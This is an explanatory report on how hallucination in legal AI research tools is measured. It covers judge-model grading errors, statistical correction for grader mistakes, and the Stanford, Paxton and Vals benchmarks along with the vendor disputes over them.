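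Agreement between tests can mislead too. Larger models do better at almost everything, so two tests of unrelated abilities may rank models alike simply because both rankings follow size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate ability from size. Social scientists usually treat test scores as noisy signs of a few hidden abilities, but when researchers apply this approach to AI, the main "ability" they find is often a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have statistical models that include size but ignore measurement error. Kearns combined the approaches in a statistical model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some error.

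Kearns fitted a model to results from a public leaderboard of language models. It explained the scores better than the social scientists' model, after allowing for complexity, and predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' model. A benchmark's builder can therefore partly measure construct validity by checking whether a score reflects an ability that also predicts results on other tasks. Kearns did not apply the method to hallucination. That would require results for many models on many hallucination tests, so the method cannot validate one score on its own in a vendor's brochure. It would also require the models' sizes, which the makers of most commercial systems keep secret.

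### How judge models go wrong

Many of the newer benchmarks use models to judge answers, because people are too slow and expensive to read thousands of them. A judge model can make mistakes by applying the wrong definition of hallucination. Suppose a question asks who wrote the majority opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, the reference answer is "Harry Blackmun", and a model replies that Blackmun wrote it in 1973. The year is correct but isn't in the reference answer. A judge that looks for factual errors should pass the reply, while one that requires the reference to support every claim should fail it.

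In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer general questions, and a person labelled each of the 900 answers for factual errors. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven judge models then graded the same answers under different instructions.

Changing the judge's instructions had the largest effect on GPT-5.4, one of the leading models earlier in 2026. The human labeller found hallucinations in 153 of the 300 answers by Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 when told to look for support in the reference answer, but 176 when the instructions asked for factual errors and explained that missing information is not a contradiction. Claude Opus 4.7 came within ten of the human count under either instruction. So two published hallucination rates can differ by tens of points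 because of a few sentences in the judge's prompt, even when the judge is a capable model.

AI judges can be too lenient or too strict on legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave every answer a higher mark than the official examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses they had identified. The AI judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. It marked 37.9% of answers wrong, compared with 28.0% for human graders, often because a correct answer lacked detail.

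Detailed grading instructions help some judge models. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) broke each case into issues and checked whether an answer covered each one and reached the right conclusion. Licensed Korean lawyers agreed strongly with one another. The stronger judge models agreed well with the lawyers, but the weaker ones did not.

A judge may also be reliable at detecting hallucinations but not at classifying them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, reports a kappa of 0.91 between its judge and human labels on whether a response was a hallucination. The two agreed only 67% of the time on the type of hallucination. The kappa may be slightly inflated, because the researchers re-examined every case where the human and judge labels differed before settling the human labels.

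People also worry that a judge will favour its own output. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared how well a judge agreed with people when grading its own answers and when grading those of another company's model, and found no sign of favouritism. This is reassuring, but it covers only one judge on one task, and the check is easy enough to repeat.

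Human graders are not always more reliable than model graders. For *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark on writing legal briefs, a qualified author reviewed the ratings from the experts and the judge model and concluded that the model's were more reliable. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one reviewer on the team that built the judge, but it is a reason to recheck both labels when they disagree.

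An LLM judge that performs well on average may still be poor at a particular job. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole set, which many developers would consider respectable. But picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Much of the correlation came from differences in average answer quality between prompts. A firm that wants a judge to choose between two drafts of the same clause should test it on that task.

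### PARCEL, a test of legal hallucination detectors

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models can tell if a judgment supports what a lawyer says about it. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that American lawyers put after a citation to say why the case matters. An example is "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

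Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracted more than 700 parentheticals from 85 briefs filed in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, and 180 were kept as examples of style. A language model then read 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025 and wrote 849 new claims that the decisions supported. It altered these to produce two kinds of false claim. Refuted claims contradict the decision, for instance by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissent. "Not found" claims add something the decision doesn't contain, such as a precedent it never cites. Of the 3,396 claims in the finished set, half are refuted, a quarter are supported and a quarter are "not found".

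Seven models received the full decision and one claim at a time, and had to classify each claim as supported, refuted or not found. The most dangerous mistake is calling a false claim supported, because a lawyer might then leave it in a brief.

| Detector | Overall accuracy | Refuted claims called supported | "Not found" claims called supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
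| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

All seven detectors were worse at detecting when something was missing than when something was contradicted. On average, they correctly classified 97% of claims that altered a legal condition, but only 72% of those that added an uncited precedent. Llama 3.3 scored 24% on the latter. These models are all about a year old or more, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the ranking.

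The synthetic errors limit what the figures can show. A language model wrote them to order, and its subtle mistakes may differ from those that research tools make in actual use. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, also extracted the parentheticals that guided the writing, which may have given it an advantage. Three-quarters of the claims are false, whereas lawyers usually cite cases that support their claims. Demir and Canbaz do not report having lawyers check the labels.

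One of the hardest claims shows why such a check would help. It describes an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision states only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. PARCEL labels the claim "not found", and Demir and Canbaz say the models that accepted it wrongly relied on outside knowledge. They are right if the text alone must support the claim. But a lawyer checking a brief would probably accept it, and might be annoyed by a tool that flagged it.

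### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a builder knows how often a grader is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the overall rate. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The flags come from two groups, the hallucinations it catches and the sound answers it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

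Suppose a legal tool hallucinates in 2% of its answers, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are hallucinated, and the grader flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound answers, which is 49. The 65 flags give an observed rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Most of the flags are false alarms because sound answers are so much more common than hallucinated ones.

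Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge model flags 6.5% of answers as hallucinated. If it catches 80% of hallucinations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound answers (its specificity), the corrected hallucination rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015/0.75, which is 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to judge models. The benchmark's builder estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers graded by both people and the judge.

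Correcting for a grader's mistakes can change the measured error rate a lot, even when the grader is good. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and the paper's figures imply that it caught 97% of wrong answers and passed 85% of right ones. If it marked 20% of another system's answers wrong, the corrected error rate would be about 6%. On average, the seven PARCEL detectors caught 92% of false claims and passed 97.8% of supported ones. A detector with those averages would flag 4% of the claims made by a tool when only 2% were false.

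The formula corrects only the total, so the builder still does not know which 16 of the 65 flagged answers are hallucinations or which 4 the grader missed.

### When the correction fails

The correction needs a grader whose sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the grader flags hallucinated and sound answers equally often, so its flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

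Low hallucination rates are hard to measure even with a good grader. Suppose the builder in the example has slightly misjudged the grader's specificity. With the same observed rate of 6.5%, a specificity of 96% would imply a true rate of 3.3%, and a specificity of 94% would imply 0.7%. At 93%, the formula gives a negative rate. To estimate a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the builder would need people to check roughly 1,800 sound answers. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration answers are enough for an interval ten points wide, which is too wide to distinguish 2% from 6.5%.

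The grader's error rates must also be the same in the calibration set as in the test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the tested system and the one used for calibration differ in accuracy, as long as the grader is equally good at grading both. But a new model might make fewer crude errors and a larger share of subtle ones, and the PARCEL results suggest that the grader's sensitivity would then fall.

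Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a severe case of judge bias in a comparison of two small models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of calibration answers widened that false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that included only values that favored Qwen. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to only 1.09, compared with 1.38 for Qwen's.

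Calibrating the judge separately for each model would have revealed the difference, but it would have doubled the human work. Some researchers accept the risk of reusing one calibration. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's errors on pairs of reviews that included AI-written ones, then applied the correction to pairs written only by people. Its authors acknowledge that this relies on an untested assumption.

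A reported failure rate of zero can be especially misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a judge never raises a false alarm, a reported rate of 1% implies a true rate of around 5%. But if it reports 0%, the same correction still gives 0%, however many failures it misses. Only independent checks by people can show whether the zero is accurate.

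### The case for automated grading

The main argument for judge models is that they are cheaper than human graders. Commey (2026) estimates in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that grading 1,000 outputs costs more than $1,000 and takes several days with people, but costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours with a judge model. These are rough figures for evaluation in general, and lawyers would cost more. Masimov and colleagues spent under $52 on AI services for their whole project, not counting the time people spent on the audit.

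If a test is cheap, a firm can repeat it whenever something changes. In one of Commey's experiments, adding general rules to a retrieval system's prompt cut the number of test cases it passed from 26 out of 30 to 9. The rules looked harmless, and a firm that could afford only an annual review by lawyers might have used the worse version for months.

Judge models can also be more consistent than a team of human graders who get tired and whose membership changes. *FACTUM* varied the setting that controls randomness in its judge, and fewer than 1.5% of the labels changed. Consistency helps when comparing two versions of a tool, if the judge's errors affect both equally. It doesn't make the labels more accurate, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

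Defenders of automated grading still want people involved. Commey asks for a sample reviewed by humans and a record of the exact prompts and model versions. Valjakka and colleagues want builders to state which definition of hallucination they use and to test the judge against human labels that use that definition. Fiedler asks builders to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, say whether they calibrated it separately for each model, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor.

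If people are already labelling a sample, the builder could estimate the error rate from their labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when adding a judge gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of human labelling. If about half the answers are wrong, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs to score above roughly 85% on both. By the same formula, if only 2% are wrong, it needs just over 98%. None of the seven judges they tried on one benchmark of human preferences was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another. For a legal tool that is already fairly accurate, having lawyers check a random sample will often give a better estimate of the hallucination rate than adding a judge.

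A model that grades answers can help lawyers decide what else to check. Masimov and colleagues had a second, stronger model recheck 300 claims that their first checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. A doctor found that 3 of those 11 claims were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 drawn at random from the rest.

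## How often do legal research tools hallucinate when tested?

In spring 2024, researchers from Stanford and Yale found that three AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions. Both companies disputed the findings, and the products have changed since. In 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that three smaller legal products and ChatGPT outscored a group of lawyers. Vals AI did not report a hallucination rate, and its results did not include the largest vendors.

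### The Stanford test

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. When they began selling AI research tools in late 2023, they presented RAG as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG had cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for these claims.

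In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three of the tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, searches only the practical guides that the company's lawyers write. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without giving it access to any documents.

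There were four categories of question:

- 80 general research questions, such as practice questions for the bar exam and requests to explain a legal doctrine;
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagree or a court has recently changed the law;
- 22 false-premise questions, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels;
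- 30 factual recall questions, such as who wrote an opinion or what year a court decided a case.

The researchers preregistered the 202 questions by posting them in a public archive before running the test, which kept them from picking questions they already knew the tools would fail. They had tried only one of the questions beforehand. They later reworded 15 to correct or clarify them, and excluding those lowers each system's hallucination rate by one to four percentage points.

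The researchers pasted each question into the legal tools by hand, in a new conversation. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's tool in late May. To make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, they told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The instruction not to hedge discouraged admissions of ignorance and may have raised GPT-4's error rate.

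### Grading the answers

Graders with legal expertise first decided whether each answer was correct. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it was beside the point, while a partial answer with no false statements passed. The graders then checked whether the sources cited in the correct answers supported them. Every answer ended up with one of three labels:

- accurate, if it was correct and grounded;
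- incomplete, if the tool declined to answer, said something irrelevant, or left a key claim without a citation;
- hallucinated, if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

Suppose a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" counts as accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and as incomplete if it cites nothing. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it counts as a hallucination even though the answer is true.

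LexisNexis used a much narrower definition. Its promise of "hallucination-free" citations meant only that each link led to a real document, so an answer could keep that promise and still be worthless. For example, when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real opinion by another judge.

The Stanford grading rules were strict in places. Ten questions asked for a citation in the standard American legal format, and an answer that left out a required court name counted as incorrect and therefore as a hallucination. These questions had little effect on the totals, accounting for only four of the 66 hallucinations in Westlaw's tool and one of the 34 in Lexis+ AI.

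Three graders divided the answers among themselves. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, relabelled a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 41 (85.4%, with a kappa of 0.77). That is good agreement for legal work, but the sample is small, and seven disagreements make small differences between tools unreliable.

### Results for each tool

These percentages are based on the counts for all four systems in the paper's appendix. With 202 questions, the overall hallucination rates have a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points.

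| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate, but Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often. Ask Practical Law AI's rate stayed down because it gave incomplete answers to most of the questions. Its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded almost as often as GPT-4's. A deployment test that set only a maximum hallucination rate would have passed both products or failed both.

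Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 but was accurate less often. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

The type of question mattered too:

| Share of answers hallucinated | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80 questions) | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
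| Place or date (70) | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise (22) | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall (30) | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

The legal tools had their clearest advantage on factual recall, where they could look up facts that GPT-4 had to recall. Questions with false premises caused less trouble than the researchers had feared. GPT-4 went wrong on only two of the 22 questions, and Lexis+ AI sometimes corrected the user's mistake and cited the right law. Westlaw's tool did worst on the two categories closest to everyday legal research.

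### What went wrong

Many of the errors were incorrect accounts of real cases. In *Robers v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has not thereby got back part of the loan money, but Westlaw's tool gave the opposite holding. Another of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on unauthorized camping on state land as current law and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that had struck it down.

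To identify likely causes, the team compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% in Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often after the tool had found relevant documents. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. These explanations are partly guesswork, because the products did not show which passages the model had received.

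Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases flagged by KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case is still good law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations also removed the citation a lawyer would need to spot the error.

### The dispute with the vendors

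The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the product manager Emily Colbert objected that the company had not built Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions that its guides did not cover. This explains the incomplete answers well but the 34 hallucinations less well, since the tool should have declined those questions too. Colbert said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research would suit the study better and was confident of positive results. Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access, and they found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as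 Ask Practical Law AI.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests on hundreds of real research questions had found about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team's questions included types that Westlaw customers rarely or never asked.

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) treated Dahn's figure as a 10% error rate and compared it with the Stanford hallucination rate of 33%. The two rates measure different things, because the Stanford team counted incomplete answers separately. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) also gave the closer comparison, 90% accuracy against 42%. If Thomson Reuters counted incomplete answers as accurate, the fair comparison would be 90%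 against 67%, which is still a large gap.

The Stanford counts allow a partial test of Dahn's explanation. He did not name the unusual types of question, but false premises and factual recall are the obvious candidates. Without those two categories, the accuracy of Westlaw's tool rises only to 45%, and its hallucination rate also rises, from 33% to 37%. The hallucination rate rises because the tool gave incomplete rather than false answers to most of the recall questions.

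A different mix of the four categories could not produce 90% either, because only 73% of the tool's answers were accurate in its best category, false premises. Either customers' questions were easier than the Stanford team's, or the company graded more leniently, or the Stanford graders were too harsh. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company's test set is not public. The Stanford team released half of its questions, with the tools' answers and the labels, and kept the other half for future tests.

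LexisNexis' chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study found, but the company also used the study in its marketing. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI was more than three times as accurate as a Thomson Reuters product. That ratio fits Ask Practical Law AI, which declined most of the questions. Lexis+ AI was about one and a half times as accurate as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

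Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test whether RAG had solved the hallucination problem, as the marketing implied. Their results are strong evidence that it had not. The researchers do not claim to have measured how often lawyers get hallucinated answers, and their results are much weaker evidence about the error rate a particular firm should expect.

The figures also date from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and Magesh and colleagues say their results do not apply to it if its performance differs. A firm choosing between Lexis and Westlaw in late 2026 should not rely on these figures.

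### Paxton AI's two 94% claims

Thomson Reuters responded to a public test by citing a private one. Paxton AI, a smaller legal AI company, tested its own products on public Stanford data and advertised the results. Paxton made two separate claims of about 94%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024). The two claims are easy to confuse.

The headline claim was that Paxton AI had achieved "94%+ accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". This benchmark is a collection of about 750,000 items, not the set of 202 questions, and mostly tests factual recall, such as whether a case exists or which court decided it. Paxton sampled 200 items from each of eight tasks. The six hardest tasks were not in the published data, and Paxton left out three others, which it said did not fit its testing system or its records.

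Paxton's tool answered 83.3% of the items correctly, hallucinated on 5.3% and abstained on 11.4%. The company excluded the abstentions when it calculated its average accuracy of 93.82%, which the headline rounded up to "94%+". Paxton explained all of this on its page and released its detailed results, which is far more than Thomson Reuters disclosed. But a lawyer who read only the headline would not know that the tool failed to give a correct answer about one time in six.

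Paxton AI's other claim was that its citator, a tool that checks whether later decisions have overruled a case, was 94% accurate on 2,400 examples. Guha and colleagues object that these examples are so easy that a bag-of-words model, which looks at the words in a passage but ignores their order, gets almost all of them right. This is plausible because a passage that overrules a case will often contain the word "overrule". Guha and colleagues quote the hallucination headline when they make this criticism, but the test they describe matches the citator's, so their objection does not undermine the 5.3% hallucination rate.

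Another weakness of the citator test is that about half of its examples were overrulings, which are far rarer in ordinary citations. The citator caught 99% of the overrulings but wrongly flagged about 10% of the other examples. If only 20 in every 1,000 citations were overrulings, those rates would produce about 98 false warnings and 20 true ones. Paxton also reported 86% accuracy on its own lawyer-reviewed test set, which may be a better guide.

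### The Vals study and its lawyer baseline

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) measured how well lawyers did on the same questions as the AI tools, which neither the Stanford researchers nor the vendors had done. Six law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, helped write 200 questions about American law of the kind that arise in private practice, along with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI gave the questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search.

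Another American firm supplied lawyers to answer the same questions. They had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources (which Vals AI calls authoritativeness) 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

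The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, and the lawyers scored 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. On sources, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Vals AI attributes this lead to the legal products' access to proprietary legal databases.

Graders gave each answer zero to three points, and an answer could earn two if it reached the right conclusion despite minor errors or omissions. An accuracy score of 80% therefore does not mean that 20% of the answers contained errors. A product would score 80% if 60% of its answers each lost one point for a minor flaw and the rest were perfect. A product that got a fifth of its answers completely wrong and the rest perfect would earn the same score, but it would be much more dangerous for a lawyer to use.

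The Vals scores also don't show how many answers contained a hallucination as the Stanford team defined it. The Stanford team counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained even one minor false statement, whereas under the Vals rules that answer might lose only one point out of three. Missing answers also lowered the Vals scores. Counsel Stack failed to respond four times and Midpage three times because of technical faults.

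The lawyers' scores need similarly careful interpretation. The lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero than the AI products, but they tended to write less and lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. For example, when asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, they cited the statute and one court ruling but did not explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored between 80% and 100%. A supervising partner could have asked the lawyers for more, but the study did not allow follow-up questions.

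By contrast, the lawyers outscored the AI products on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognized that the question was about a sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products either treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

Vals AI says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. These margins imply an average lead of at least 21 points for the AI products, but their lead in the overall scores is between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins in some other way, so the overall scores are safer to use.

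Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not drop. Only one question asked for a survey of all 50 states, and every participant struggled with it.

The Vals study suggests that general chatbots with web search had caught up with specialist tools on accuracy by mid-2025. GPT-4 had no search in the Stanford test a year earlier, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from better models. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the Vals study, told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025) that it did not test research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

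### The missing vendors

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were absent from the benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told Legal Tech Monitor that they had not opted in, but gave no reason. The legal research company vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

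Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication. This probably persuades more companies to take part, but the published results may leave out the products that did worst, which would make the average score too high as an estimate for legal AI in general. There is no evidence that vLex withdrew because of a bad result, but readers cannot rule it out. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

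Artificial Lawyer suggested other reasons for staying away. A large company has more to lose than a start-up from coming second, even by one percentage point. Vendors have also complained that results are out of date by the time they appear. This test's results were published three months after it was run, but Artificial Lawyer noted that the delay affected every participant equally.

The vendors argue more convincingly that such tests leave out some of the ways lawyers use the products. Vals AI sent each question as a single prompt and did not use the products' workflows for particular tasks, such as comparing the laws of all 50 states. To keep the grading anonymous, it also removed links to the vendors' databases from the answers. A lawyer using Westlaw or Lexis can follow such links to the source, ask a follow-up question and check whether a case is still good law. Dahn said lawyers can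 typically identify inaccurate answers quickly this way, and that customers were enthusiastic about Westlaw's tool even when they had found mistakes in it.

These features could make a product more useful and help lawyers catch its errors, but they do not correct false answers. Dahn cited customer feedback as evidence that lawyers catch the errors, but gave no measured detection rate. Westlaw tended to leave out citations to overruled cases, which would have made some of the errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues agree that the tools can be valuable as a first step in research if lawyers check the key claims against the sources.

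### Who should run the tests?

Whoever runs a benchmark makes choices that can change the result. Guha and colleagues identify six such choices and consider how four kinds of organization would handle them.

| Choice | Vendors | Law firms | Academics | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Favour narrow tasks that suit their product | Focus on their own needs | May not know how lawyers use the tools | Have a mandate to cover a wide range |
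| Test items | Favour items the product handles well | Know what real queries look like | Rarely see real queries | Lack technical expertise |
| Way of running the test | Can pick flattering settings | Can match actual use | Can apply rigorous, standard methods | Lack technical expertise |
| Measurements | Favour averages that hide weak spots | Measure what matters in practice | Report failures as well as successes | Struggle to judge legal quality |
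| Systems | Choose which version to enter | Test only what they use | Cannot afford to test many | Have a mandate to cover the market |
| Openness | Keep data secret for commercial reasons | Keep results from competitors | Publish everything, so developers can train on it | Can disclose what serves the public |

Some of these problems have already occurred outside law. Google used an unusual prompting method on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and announced that its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4. When researchers tested both models the same way, GPT-4 scored higher. The version of its model that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, differed from the one it released to the public.

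Even an honestly chosen measure can hide a serious weakness. One medical AI system for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated, who most needed the diagnosis. A legal tool could have the same problem if it did well on federal cases but badly on the state law that a firm practises.

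The four categories are a simplification. The Stanford researchers are academics, but they held back half of their questions, which reduces the risk that developers will train on them. Vals AI, which fits none of the four, got realistic questions from law firms and used independent graders, but its withdrawal rule let vendors influence which systems appeared in the results.

Guha and colleagues are not neutral in the dispute either. Two of them, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, also worked on the Stanford test that Thomson Reuters criticized. Guha once consulted for Casetext, an AI company that Thomson Reuters later bought, and Manning advises several AI companies. They disclose the business ties, and their analysis applies to academic tests as well as commercial ones, but their account of the Thomson Reuters dispute still deserves slightly less weight.

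Guha and colleagues propose three models of public benchmarking for different budgets, because no single group is good at everything. The most expensive is an independent body that writes the questions, tests a wide range of products and publishes the results regularly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done this for face recognition since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and the institute tests them on private data, which makes cheating harder. The institute would need more money and staff to do the same for legal AI, and Guha and colleagues doubt that a federal agency could write good tests of state law.

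With less money, a coordinating body could organize a consortium. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the test, law firms would provide funding and lawyers to grade answers, and vendors would give technical help. The model is MLPerf, which academics and large companies started in 2018 to compare the speed of AI hardware. Thomson Reuters has some sympathy with the idea, since in his reply to the Stanford team, Dahn proposed a consortium to develop legal benchmarks. The main danger is that law firms would steer the tests towards their own work and insist on seeing the results first.

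The cheapest option is to give researchers grants for small, specific tests. Guha and colleagues would first fund tests of tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer. A large firm can test a product before buying it, but a tenant facing eviction has no practical way to check what a chatbot says. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) lists bankruptcy and child custody as other areas where people are likely to turn to consumer chatbots. Even a test limited to eviction could become expensive, because the rules vary between counties and change over time, so a thorough test might need new questions for every county each year.

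## What does an error rate per claim say about a whole document?

The Stanford team scored whole answers, while Liu and colleagues scored individual citations. The same output can look good or bad depending on the unit scored. Suppose a tool writes 100 answers of ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are hallucinated. The claim-level hallucination rate is 2%. The answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, is 20% if the hallucinated claims fall in 20 different answers, but 2% if they make up the whole of two answers.

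Which rate matters depends on how people use the output. The error rate per claim is the relevant one for a lawyer who takes a single point from a research answer, but a lawyer who files a whole brief risks an error in any of its citations.

### The compounding formula

Suppose each claim in a document has the same probability *p* of being wrong, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong, then the chance that all *n* claims are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

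chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate, a document of 10 claims has a 9.6% chance of containing an error, and a document of 100 claims has a 63% chance.

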